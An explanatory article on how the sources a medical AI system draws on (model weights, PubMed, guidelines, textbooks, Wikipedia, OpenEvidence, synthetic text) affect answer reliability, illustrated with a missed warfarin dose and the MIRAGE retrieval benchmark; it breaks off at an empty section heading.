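# How the choice of source affects the reliability of medical AI answers: curated databases, Wikipedia, the open web and synthetic text

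## How a medical AI system finds what it says

Medical AI systems answer health questions in ordinary language. Nearly all of them now use a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Patients use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and clinicians also use specialised commercial tools such as OpenEvidence. A source is any document or collection from which such a system takes the content of an answer, such as a drug label, a library of clinical guidelines, Wikipedia, or a web page that nobody has checked.

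Content reaches an answer by three routes. The model can produce it from its weights, the numbers learned in training, without looking anything up. The system can search a corpus (a fixed collection of documents) or the live web and pass the results to the model. The content can also come from synthetic text, which is text written by an AI model.

One question can be answered in all three ways. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, every evening at six. At eight the next morning, the patient finds yesterday's tablet still in the box and asks a chatbot whether to take it now. A wrong answer could do harm, because warfarin can cause major or fatal bleeding, as RemedyRepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2026), a US drug label, warns at the top. The label advises taking a missed dose as soon as possible on the same day and not doubling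 the dose the next day. The NHS's *Warfarin* page is more explicit. It advises a patient who remembers only the next day to skip the missed dose, take that day's as usual, and never take two to catch up. So the patient should leave yesterday's tablet in the box and take the next one at six.

### From the model's weights

During training, software repeatedly compares the model's guess at the next word of a text with the real word and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Nobody can look up the NHS page on warfarin in those weights, even if the page was in the training text. When a patient asks about a missed dose, the model produces wording that resembles the leaflets, textbook pages and forum posts on missed doses in its training text, and the patient can't tell which of them shaped the reply.

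Warfarin is a favourable case for a model that answers from its weights, because the drug received US approval in 1954 and decades of advice about it are in print. The weights may contain nothing about a drug that came out last month. *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the weaknesses of knowledge that a model learns in training: it goes out of date, it is limited in specialised fields, and it can lead the model to invent statements.

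A model working from its weights writes citations as it writes everything else, by producing likely text, so its references can be unreliable. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts trace the references in AI answers back to their source documents. They found that some references matched no document the system had looked up. When they searched for a sample of these by title, author and source, they could not confirm that all of them existed.

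### From retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first searches for passages, which are short pieces of documents, and gives them to a language model to answer from. Xiong, Jin and colleagues built the open-source toolkit MedRAG in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), and Kim's team later reused it. MedRAG shows the usual sequence.

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages. Xiong's team kept each PubMed abstract whole, made each paragraph of the clinical reference StatPearls a passage under its own headings, and cut textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters. According to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), long passages bring in irrelevant text, while short ones are easier to find but may lack context. One remedy is to let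 neighbouring passages overlap, for example by a quarter of their length. Another is to search half-length pieces and then give the model the longer passage around each match. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) cites a result from clinical decision support in which splitting that adapts to the text gave 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for fixed-size pieces.

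On the warfarin page, for example, the advice on missed doses begins with an instruction to take the dose "as soon as you remember", and the next sentence gives the rule for the following day. If the page is split between these sentences, the first passage matches the page but is wrong for a patient who asks the next morning.

Next, the system matches the question to the passages, which it can do in two main ways. One is to match by shared words, usually with a formula named BM25, which ranks a passage higher the more of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. This works well for a drug name but badly when the patient writes "forgot my blood thinner" and the passage uses "missed dose" and "anticoagulant".

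Matching by numerical similarity gets round this. A second, smaller model, the encoder, turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and its training has pushed texts that belong together towards similar lists. A common score multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products:

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

An encoder turns the question and each passage into lists of hundreds of numbers, and the system scores a passage by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, if a question about a missed dose becomes (0.9, 0.1), a passage on missed doses (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a passage on side effects (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. MedCPT, the encoder that Kim's team used, was trained to match searches with articles using 255 million clicks in the search logs of PubMed, the US index of biomedical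 papers.

A passage whose list of numbers is similar to the question's is on a similar topic, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Kim's system returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one of the models used them in its reply. Many systems therefore run both kinds of matching and merge the two rankings. The usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + its rank) from each ranking and adds the scores. A passage that comes third in both rankings gets 2/63, or about 0.032, so it ranks above one that comes first in one ranking and is missing from the other, which gets 1/61, or about 0.016.

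The system then keeps the top k passages. Xiong's team kept 32 by default and Kim's team kept 16. A larger k makes it more likely that the needed passage is among them, but also that it is surrounded by many useless ones.

After retrieval, the software pastes the passages into the model's input as ordinary text. In MedRAG, the input starts with an instruction to answer as a medical expert using the relevant documents, followed by the passages, the question, and a request to reason step by step. The model has no separate channel for evidence, so it processes the passages as part of the same text as the question. The order of the passages also affects accuracy, which Xiong and colleagues found was lowest when the passage containing the answer was in the middle.

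Finally, the model generates the answer and, if instructed, adds citations. The citations are also generated text, so having sixteen real passages in the prompt makes it much easier for the model to cite a real source but does not guarantee that it will. The model also still draws on what it learned in training, so a correct answer about warfarin may come entirely from training rather than from the passage it cites.

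Live web search works the same way, except that the system uses a search engine to look through whatever is online that day instead of a fixed set of prepared documents. Some operators restrict the search to a short list of approved sites, which is called whitelisting.

### From text that another model wrote

Synthetic text reaches a medical AI system by the same routes as other text. It can enter the weights, when a developer trains a model on questions and answers that another model wrote, or come through retrieval, when a search returns a web page that a model wrote. It can also be put directly into the input, as when one model drafts a note on missed warfarin doses and another answers from the note.

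This route differs from the others in where the text comes from. A drug label comes from a manufacturer and the NHS page has a review date, 24 February 2026, but a generated note may have neither an accountable source nor a review date. If the model that generated the note left out the next-day rule, a model that uses the note can restore the rule only from its own weights, which may have the same fault.

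In a mixed form that is already common, the system asks the model for a draft answer and uses the draft, instead of the patient's own words, as the search query. The draft contains medical terms that a lay question lacks, but any mistakes in it carry over into the search. In one of Kim's cases, the draft answer about a sick child favoured parvovirus B19 infection. The search was therefore for parvovirus, and it didn't find evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

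### Four questions about any answer

Whether an answer is reliable breaks down into four questions, and people often run them together:

1. Is the source right?
2. Did the search find the relevant passage?
3. Does the passage support the statement that cites it?
4. Is the final answer accurate and complete?

An answer is supported if the cited document says what the answer attributes to it, accurate if it is medically correct, and complete if it includes what the patient or clinician needs.

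Even if the NHS warfarin page is correct, a toy system that searches only that page can fail in at least three ways when a patient asks about a missed dose. The search might return only the section on taking too much warfarin, which shares several words with the question, and miss the relevant passage. Or it might find the missed-dose section, but the model could write "take both tablets this evening" and cite the page, which forbids exactly this. Or the model could write "take it as soon as you remember" and cite the page, which supports the advice word for word, but a patient who follows it at eight in the morning and takes the next tablet at six that evening will have taken two doses in ten hours.

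Real systems fail at the same points. In another of Kim's cases, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study that used 400 mg to measure how the body handles the drug and did not examine which dose was safe.

Kim and colleagues measured completeness by breaking expert answers into "must-have statements", single facts without which an answer is inadequate. A doctor's list for the warfarin question might contain four: skip yesterday's tablet, take this evening's as usual, never take two to catch up, and write down the missed dose. A reply that reads only "skip it" is accurate but covers one of the four. They used the same list to judge retrieval, counting a passage as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement. This is a good design, but a cited passage can contain something the patient needs without supporting the sentence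 that cites it. The method also doesn't identify wrong sources, because a passage that contradicts a must-have statement gets the same label as an unrelated one.

It can be hard to tell which source is right, even about one missed warfarin tablet. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises British health professionals, notes that manufacturers' leaflets differ. It considers it safe to follow the leaflet, and also gives the rule from the record book that warfarin patients carry, which says that patients should take a forgotten dose before midnight and skip it after midnight. North Bristol NHS Trust's *Warfarin therapy* sets a limit of six hours, and University of Iowa Health Care's *How does warfarin work?* sets a limit of twelve. The midnight and six-hour rules agree for someone who takes the tablet at 6 p.m., but if someone who takes it at 8 a.m. remembers at 5 p.m., the midnight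 rule allows the tablet and the six-hour rule does not.

A leaflet from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, goes furthest, advising patients on a 24-hour schedule to take a missed dose as soon as possible, "even if at the scheduled dose and time". It then gives worked examples. Read literally, the advice means the patient who missed yesterday's tablet should take it at eight in the morning, whereas the NHS advises skipping it. A passage that ended before the examples would also leave unclear whether the patient can take two tablets together. All of these publishers are reputable, so rating publishers would not identify the right rule.

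### Kappa and the odds ratio

Answering the four questions requires graders, which may be people, rule-based programs or AI models, to score a source or an answer. Graders disagree, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can overstate how reliable they are. In *Reliability and Measurement Error*, Newman and Kohn give the example of two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal but never pick the same one. They agree on 190 of the 200 X-rays, or 95%, but on none of the 10 that either of them called abnormal.

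Kappa corrects for this. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same proportion of yes and no verdicts but assigned them at random. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are possible.

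Queen's University's *Calculating Kappa* gives an example in which two physicians examine 100 patients for swollen knees. Physician A finds swelling in 30 and physician B in 40. They agree that 25 patients have swelling and 55 don't, so their observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.80. By chance, both would say yes in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of cases and no in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, so their expected agreement (pₑ) is 0.54. Kappa is then 0.26 / 0.46, or about 0.57. The radiologists agree in 95% of cases, but their kappa is about −0.03.

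Kappa is calculated the same way when one of the graders is a machine. For Kim's study, a medical student and GPT-4o sorted 293 statements into essential and optional ones. They agreed on 80.9% of them, compared with about 57% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.554. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, though the scale's inventors offered no evidence for those cut-offs. Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa.

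The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no association. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, warn against reading it as a ratio of probabilities when the event is common. For example, if 80 of 100 answers from one source are correct and 60 of 100 from another, the odds ratio is (80/20) / (60/40), or about 2.7, but a correct answer is only 1.33 times as likely from the first source.

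## What curated databases and Wikipedia contain, and who checks them

A source's accuracy depends partly on what its owners let in and who checks the text afterwards. The main medical collections differ in both, and in how much of each document a system can search.

### PubMed

Most developers of medical search systems begin with PubMed. Xiong and colleagues describe it as the most widely used literature resource and note that many earlier teams searched nothing else. The US National Library of Medicine launched PubMed in 1996. It is an index in which each record describes one publication and usually includes its abstract. According to the library's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*, PubMed does not contain full articles, although many records link to them.

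The National Library of Medicine counted more than 37 million records in PubMed in December 2023, and the total passed 40 million in 2025. About 31 million of the 2023 records belonged to MEDLINE, an older database of journal articles. Publishers submit journals for inclusion in MEDLINE to an advisory committee, which considers the quality, originality and importance of their content. MEDLINE includes more than 5,200 journals. The other six million or so records include articles from journals that deposit full text in PubMed Central (PMC), the library's free archive, as well as manuscripts by NIH-funded researchers and most of the books in Bookshelf, its online book collection. A few have nothing to do with medicine, such as records on plate tectonics, because some general science journals have their geology papers included along with their biology papers.

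The National Library of Medicine's *Disclaimer* makes clear that inclusion in its databases is not an endorsement. Once the library has accepted a journal, it does not judge individual articles, and it relies on publishers to submit corrections. An NIH-funded author's manuscript can enter even if the journal fell short of the library's standards, because NIH does not dictate where its grantees publish. Some records are preprints, which nobody has peer reviewed, and a letter to the editor gets the same kind of record number as a large trial.

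This leaves room for some bad papers. Predatory journals put income ahead of scholarship and often mislead authors about their practices. In *Predatory journals*, Laine, Babski and colleagues (2025), mostly medical journal editors but including an official of the library, warn that such journals spread unvetted and fraudulent health information. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* (2025) cites one check in which few articles in predatory biomedical journals reported ethics approval, funding or how the researchers allocated patients to treatments. It cites another in which randomised trials from suspect physical therapy journals scored lower on a standard appraisal scale than trials from other journals. Even a few such papers could matter to an AI system, because a search that ranks abstracts by similarity to the question will rank a careless trial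 as high as a careful one on the same topic.

The National Library of Medicine publishes the whole PubMed database as a set of files each winter and keeps it current with daily updates. *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) lists 1,334 files, all of which a developer must load before the first update. Without the updates, the developer's copy falls behind by roughly a million records a year.

Software now assigns subject headings to new records. The library also labels records by type, and it added the type "Evidence Synthesis" for 2026. These type labels could help a system prefer a summary of many trials to a single published letter, but a system that stores only titles and abstracts cannot use them.

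Many systems have only titles and abstracts. Xiong's team started with more than 36 million PubMed records and kept the 23.9 million that had a valid title and abstract, which removed about a third of the index. For each remaining paper, the system had a summary of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). An abstract on two blood thinners will usually report strokes and major bleeds, but the list of excluded patients and any advice on missed doses are usually in the full text.

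BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), a summary of an audit of chatbots, reports that they can typically draw only on open-access and publicly available articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies. For a paywalled paper, a chatbot may therefore have only the abstract, which the authors wrote to present their main result.

### Clinical guidelines and GRADE

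A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel of experts draws up for a condition after collecting and grading the studies on it. The World Health Organization and most other large guideline bodies use a grading system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

Certainty has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. It expresses how confident the panel is that the true effect of a treatment lies close to the estimate from the studies. The panel rates each outcome separately, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence for preventing strokes and low-certainty evidence on bleeding. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five problems:

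- flaws in how researchers ran the studies;
- results that conflict between studies;
- patients or treatments that differ from those in the question;
- estimates too imprecise to settle it;
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

Suppose a panel using GRADE asks whether a new blood thinner prevents more strokes than warfarin. It finds four randomised trials, so the evidence starts with a high rating. In all four, the doctors who decided whether a patient had had a stroke knew which drug the patient was taking, so the panel lowers the rating to moderate. The combined estimate ranges from a large benefit to a slight harm, so the panel lowers the rating again, to low. Another panel could reasonably have lowered it once or three times, because GRADE makes the reasons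 explicit but leaves the judgement to the panel.

The panel then decides whether its recommendation is strong or weak (some bodies say "conditional"), based on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefit and harm, how much patients' preferences vary, and cost. A strong recommendation means that nearly all patients in that situation should get the treatment, and a weak one means that the right choice depends on the patient. A panel can make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence. For example, it may strongly recommend vitamin K for a patient on warfarin who is bleeding into the brain, because the patient may otherwise die.

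Many panels signal the strength of a recommendation by verb, writing "we recommend" for strong and "we suggest" for weak. AI answers can easily lose this distinction. If a model paraphrases "we suggest" as "patients should", it turns a weak recommendation into a strong one, and the citation will still look right to anyone who checks only the topic.

National guidelines differ even when panels read the same trials. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) considers cost, for example, while the US Preventive Services Task Force does not. Guidelines also differ because of when panels searched for studies, the underlying risk in the population, and how much harm panels accept for a given benefit. Since 2017, the main American heart associations have set the threshold for high blood pressure at 130/80, while NICE uses 140/90 for a reading in the clinic. A clinic reading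 of 134/84 therefore counts as high blood pressure under the American guideline but not under NICE's. An AI system that retrieves a guideline without its country can accurately report advice that doesn't apply to the patient.

Guidelines are also hard to collect for use in an AI system. Hundreds of societies and agencies publish them, often as long PDFs with the recommendations in tables, and revise them on their own schedules. PubMed covers those published in journals, usually only as abstracts. None of the four collections in Xiong's toolkit is a guideline library, so developers who want one have to build it. Splitting the documents into passages can separate a recommendation from its grade or from a restriction, such as one limiting it to patients over 65.

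### Textbooks and StatPearls

Textbooks cover settled knowledge, and editors and specialist reviewers check them before printing. They can be out of date because a new edition takes years and a corpus may hold an old one. The textbook corpus in Xiong's toolkit consists of 18 books that students use for the US medical licensing exam. Another team had compiled it by 2021, so it doesn't cover drugs approved since then.

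StatPearls is closer to a reference for working clinicians. Clinicians, including some still in training, write its articles, and editors review them. Each article carries the date of its last update. Xiong's team used the 9,330 articles that were publicly available through Bookshelf. Library staff choose which publications to put on Bookshelf, but under the same disclaimer, the library does not vouch for individual StatPearls articles.

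Update schedules differ among similar references. GeneReviews, which covers inherited diseases, revises its peer-reviewed articles every four or five years, or sooner if something important changes. Articles in Medscape's reference, formerly eMedicine, pass three rounds of review by physicians and one by a pharmacist, and the publisher promises to update them at least yearly.

The relative size of the collections matters once a developer merges them. Xiong's team pooled 54.2 million passages from four collections. Wikipedia supplied 55% of them, PubMed 44%, and StatPearls and the textbooks together about 0.8%. A search can still find a StatPearls paragraph because it ranks passages by similarity to the query, not by the size of their source, but that paragraph competes with many abstracts and encyclopedia entries on nearby topics.

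### OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

Some companies' selling point is that their tools answer clinicians from medical literature or licensed references and leave out the open web. OpenEvidence is the best known, and the company says about 40% of US physicians use it. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, a University of British Columbia page, lists PubMed, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* among the tool's sources and puts its coverage at over 35 million peer-reviewed publications in PubMed. That figure is high for peer-reviewed work alone, because it is close to the size of the whole index, which also includes preprints, letters and books.

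OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes a wider pool of sources that adds clinical guidelines, regulatory documents and reference materials, and reports content agreements with *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It also introduced marks in the reference list for sources that are highly relevant, new or from top journals. These marks are useful hints, but a paper can have all three and still not support the sentence that cites it.

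Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three with attribution errors, which is an improvement on the references that Kim's team could not trace. They checked whether the references existed and what kind they were, but not whether they supported the answers.

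In 2026 OpenEvidence also launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the evidence behind each answer in real time and which the company says is built on GRADE. But a GRADE panel rates all the relevant studies it can find on an outcome, while EvidenceGrade rates only the studies that the answer used. If the search missed two trials with the opposite result, the rating can't reflect the conflict.

UpToDate Expert AI answers only from UpToDate, a subscription reference whose topic reviews physicians write, edit and revise as new studies appear. UpToDate uses a version of GRADE for its recommendations. A clinician who doubts an answer can open the topic review behind it, which is signed by named authors. The tool can't answer from a study that UpToDate's editors haven't yet incorporated. In *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026), the publisher, Wolters Kluwer, says it built the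 product around clinical intent, knowledge integrity and potential risks. Only outside testing can show whether the product meets those aims.

Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) describes a dispute over the outside testing. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared both products with three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Three AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and the general models did better. Peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the answers to those questions. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Twelve physicians rated the replies blind, with three rating each reply, and the general models again did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher outside the study, thought the physicians'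 ratings were the most compelling part but noted that they would favor fluent, conversational replies.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat general models, but the company helped design and run the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither result settles which performs better, and both are weak evidence about the effect of sources, since the products differ from the general models in the language model as well as in the material they search. Separating the two effects requires experiments that use the same model and change only the corpus.

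There is little other evidence on OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found eleven peer-reviewed studies up to January 2026 and judged the evidence heterogeneous. Independent checking is also harder because access is limited to verified health professionals. According to UBC Wiki, this excludes librarians, whose job includes evaluating reference works.

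### Wikipedia's sourcing rule

English Wikipedia has more than 45,000 medical articles, viewed nearly 1.8 billion times a year, according to *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* (2024). Anyone can edit most of them, but the 2020 wording of Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, required all biomedical information to be based on published secondary sources and reflect current knowledge. Ideal sources include review articles (especially systematic reviews), professional books by experts, and guidelines from national and international bodies.

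Wiki Education's *Poor medical sources*, a training page for students who edit Wikipedia as coursework, lists sources to avoid: blogs, the popular press, predatory journals and nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews. Even a study by top researchers in a top journal is excluded. According to Wiki Education's *When do these MEDRS guidelines apply?*, the rule covers health claims wherever they appear, including in articles about foods or celebrities.

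Most of what an AI system retrieves from PubMed is abstracts of single studies, which Wikipedia's editors would reject as sources for medical claims. A Wikipedia paragraph that follows the site's sourcing rule summarises many studies, and a person has judged what they show together. PubMed's advantage is that readers can see exactly who did the work and where it was published. However, Wiki Education names MDPI and Frontiers as examples of predatory publishers, and PubMed indexes many of their journals.

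The rule doesn't guarantee that editors follow it. Wikipedia's volunteers grade their own articles from "stub", for a page with little in it, up to "featured article", for one that has passed a review by other editors. Many medical pages are graded well below featured article. Wiki Education's *Experts, students enhance medical content on Wikipedia* gives "a solid 'maybe'" as its answer to whether the medical content is up to date, and that seems about right.

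### What audits of Wikipedia found

Audits of Wikipedia's medical pages disagree widely, and the newest are not the most informative. *Assessment of medical information on irritable bowel syndrome information in Wikipedia* (2024) compared English Wikipedia with its Chinese counterpart, Baidu, using pages from October 2022. Wikipedia scored higher for reliability and objectivity, but both had much room to improve. The study rated pages on general quality scales rather than checking each statement against the evidence, and it covered only a handful of gut conditions.

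The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* discusses two audits of Wikipedia's drug articles. In 2014, researchers compared articles on 100 randomly chosen drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found them 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. In 2023, another team examined articles on 100 randomly chosen chemotherapy drugs and rated nearly two-thirds as poor because they lacked basics such as how to give the drug and who should not take it. McGill attributes the gap to sampling rather than a collapse in Wikipedia's quality.

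The studies' results surely differ partly because of sampling, since cancer drugs are a specialist subject with fewer readers and editors. The rest of the difference comes from what each team counted as a failure. Most of the complaints are about omissions. Researchers who read Wikipedia's pages on five statins in 2011 found nothing false in them, but drug interactions and contraindications were often missing. These omissions can endanger a reader who needs that information, even if everything in the article is correct.

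In the best-known unfavorable study, from 2014, researchers compared Wikipedia's pages on ten of the costliest conditions in the United States with peer-reviewed papers. Scientific American reported incorrect information on all but the page on concussion. Wikipedia's editors objected, correctly, that ten articles is a small sample. The count is also a harsh measure, because a long article with one disputed sentence counts the same as an article full of errors.

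Most of these results concern the English Wikipedia, though the 2014 comparison with textbooks also covered the German edition. McGill describes a study of 19 language editions that rated the English and German articles on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, "fair" and most of the others "poor". Editors of other editions also still cite sources that the English editors have ruled out. A system that answers in a smaller language and retrieves from that edition may be using much weaker text.

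Readers do seem to learn from Wikipedia. In an experiment that McGill describes, 116 Canadian medical students took a practice exam, looked up the topics they had found hard, and took it again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to use a textbook, UpToDate or Wikipedia, and those who used UpToDate or Wikipedia did better than those who used a textbook. The trial was small and the students could already recognize bad information, so the results don't necessarily apply to patients or software.

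### If anyone can edit it

The standard objection to Wikipedia is that anyone can write anything in it. Two students once made up an inventor for the electric toaster, and the story stayed on the site for nearly a decade and reached the BBC.

Open editing may be less of a problem for Wikipedia's medical pages than it seems, though. Editors can lock a disputed page so that only accounts at least a month old with 500 edits can change it. Volunteers watch pages with sudden traffic, and WikiProject Medicine helped keep misinformation down early in the Covid-19 pandemic. More than half of the main editors have a health care background, according to *Changes in Reproductive Health Information-Seeking Behaviors After the Dobbs Decision*.

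Slow updating is the bigger worry. In 2014 Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed Wikipedia's drug articles after the US Food and Drug Administration issued new safety warnings. Editors added the warning within two weeks in 41% of cases and after about 40 days on average in another 23%. In the remaining 36%, the warning was still missing after a year. These figures are old, but there seems to be no comparable recent count. One reason for the delays may be that few readers correct the errors they notice. In a 2015 survey of students at five European medical schools, 97% had noticed an error on Wikipedia at some point, but fewer than a fifth had corrected one.

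An AI system can add a delay of its own. When an editor fixes a dose this afternoon, a reader sees the fix at once. A system with a stored copy, like the 6.5 million articles in Xiong's toolkit, gets it only when the developer downloads the encyclopedia again, and a model's weights get it only through new training. That stored copy also covers every subject, with medicine under 1% of the articles, which is presumably how Kim's system came to retrieve the comic-book Poison Ivy. (Encyclopedias that AI models write pose separate problems, since they lack Wikipedia's human editors.)

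### Coverage, currency, review and gaps

| Source | Coverage | Currency | Who reviews the text | Typical gaps for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Over 40 million records, mostly journal articles | Daily updates; a stored copy ages | Journals' peer reviewers; the library reviews journals, not articles | Full text; about a third of records had no usable abstract in Xiong and colleagues' copy |
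| Clinical guidelines | One condition and usually one country each | Irregular, often years apart | Expert panel, often with GRADE | No single collection; grade or patient group lost in splitting |
| Textbooks | Settled knowledge; 18 books in Xiong and colleagues' corpus | New edition every few years | Editors and specialists | New drugs and recent changes in practice |
| StatPearls | 9,330 articles in Xiong and colleagues' corpus | Date of last update on each article | Its own editors | Tiny share of a pooled corpus |
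| OpenEvidence | PubMed, licensed journals, guidelines, regulatory documents | Searches recent literature | Journals and panels; no editor sees each answer | Support for claims largely untested; closed to librarians |
| UpToDate Expert AI | UpToDate's own topic reviews | Continuous revision by editors | Physician authors and editors | Studies that the editors have not yet taken up |
| Wikipedia | Over 45,000 English medical articles | Minutes to more than a year | Volunteer editors, under a strict sourcing rule | Contraindications, interactions and doses; smaller languages |

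## The same questions answered from different collections

In 2024 Xiong and colleagues used their MedRAG toolkit to ask the same model the same questions while changing the collection it retrieved from.

### The MIRAGE experiment

Xiong's team first assembled MIRAGE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers). Its 7,663 multiple-choice questions come from five older sets:

- MMLU-Med, 1,089 questions from the biomedical parts of a general knowledge test;
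- MedQA, 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam;
- MedMCQA, 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams;
- PubMedQA, 500 questions about findings in PubMed abstracts, with the options yes, no and maybe;
- BioASQ, 618 yes/no questions from an annual competition, based on the biomedical literature.

PubMedQA and BioASQ normally supply the text that contains the answer. Xiong's team removed that text, so a system had to find the evidence itself. They also left the answer options out of the search, because real questions don't come with options. The model still had the options when it chose an answer.

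Six models answered every question twice, once without documents and once with 32 passages from PubMed, StatPearls, the 18 textbooks and Wikipedia combined. To compare the collections one by one, the team used only OpenAI's GPT-3.5, because it had gained the most from retrieval. That makes differences between collections easier to see, but the ranking of sources rests on this one model.

They searched each collection with BM25, with each of three encoders, and with two fusions of those methods. One fusion, RRF-4, merges the rankings from BM25 and all three encoders. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy with RRF-4, in percent. The exam column is the plain average of the MMLU-Med, MedQA and MedMCQA scores.

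| Corpus | All five sets | Three exam sets | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 64.4 | 36.0 | 74.3 |
| PubMed | 69.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| StatPearls | 56.6 | 64.3 | 30.6 | 59.7 |
| Textbooks | 57.7 | 65.8 | 30.4 | 60.7 |
| Wikipedia | 59.1 | 64.2 | 31.0 | 72.0 |
| All combined | 71.6 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 90.3 |

Averaged over all five sets, PubMed raises GPT-3.5's score by nine points, while StatPearls, textbooks and Wikipedia each leave it lower than with no documents at all. On their project page, Xiong and colleagues recommend PubMed or, if resources permit, the combination of collections. They generally advise against using any of the other collections alone, though they say these can help with exam questions.

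PubMed's lead disappears on the exam sets. GPT-3.5 scored 73.37, 64.73 and 54.75 with PubMed, an average of 64.3, and 72.91, 65.04 and 55.25 with no documents, an average of 64.4. StatPearls and Wikipedia also average within 0.2 points of no retrieval, and textbooks average 1.4 points above it. Each average has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so even the gain from textbooks could be due to chance. The combination's gain of 2.3 points is less likely to be due to chance.

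So all of PubMed's nine-point lead comes from PubMedQA and BioASQ. Those two sets hold 1,118 questions, about 15% of the benchmark, but the overall average counts each set equally and so gives them 40% of the weight. If every question counts the same, GPT-3.5 gets 59.7% without documents and 62.6% with PubMed, a lead of about three points. (The paper's headline gain of "up to 18%" is also a relative figure. It refers to GPT-3.5's rise from 60.7% to 71.6% with the combined corpus, which is about 11 points.)

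### Tests that favour their own corpus

The PubMedQA questions came from PubMed abstracts, and those abstracts were still in the PubMed corpus when Xiong's team ran the test. The search ranked the original abstract first for 79.6% of the questions. GPT-3.5 did well with a single passage and worse as the team added more. In this form, PubMedQA mostly tests whether a system can find one particular document. Clinicians sometimes need that, but a high score doesn't show that PubMed is the better source for other kinds of question.

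The other collections lowered accuracy on these sets. GPT-3.5 scored 36.0% on PubMedQA with no documents, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, and about 30% with StatPearls, textbooks or Wikipedia. On BioASQ, StatPearls lowered its score by almost 15 points. Xiong's team prompted the model to answer using the documents, so passages that never mention a finding may push it towards "no" or "maybe". This is a guess, because the team did not examine the model's reasoning. The results do suggest that a reputable but irrelevant source can be worse than none.

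Textbooks had a similar advantage on MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) introduced MedQA along with the 18-book corpus that Xiong's team reused. It reports that the books were chosen to suit the exam and that two physicians checked how many of a sample of questions the books could answer.

But the advantage was small, with textbooks raising GPT-3.5's MedQA score only from 65.0% to 66.1%. MedQA questions may be harder to search with because they average 177 tokens and usually describe a patient's whole case, whereas PubMedQA questions average 24 tokens and name their subject. A search on a long case history can match passages about the patient's age, blood pressure or previous illnesses as easily as passages about the diagnosis.

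When GPT-3.5 could draw on all four collections, the search returned more textbook and StatPearls passages for exam questions and more PubMed passages for research questions. The textbooks' share was largest for MedQA. This matching may be why the combination beat each collection used alone on the exam average. But neither type of question is much like a patient's question about a missed warfarin tablet, and MIRAGE doesn't show which collection would be best for answering that.

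### GPT-4's losses and the choice of search method

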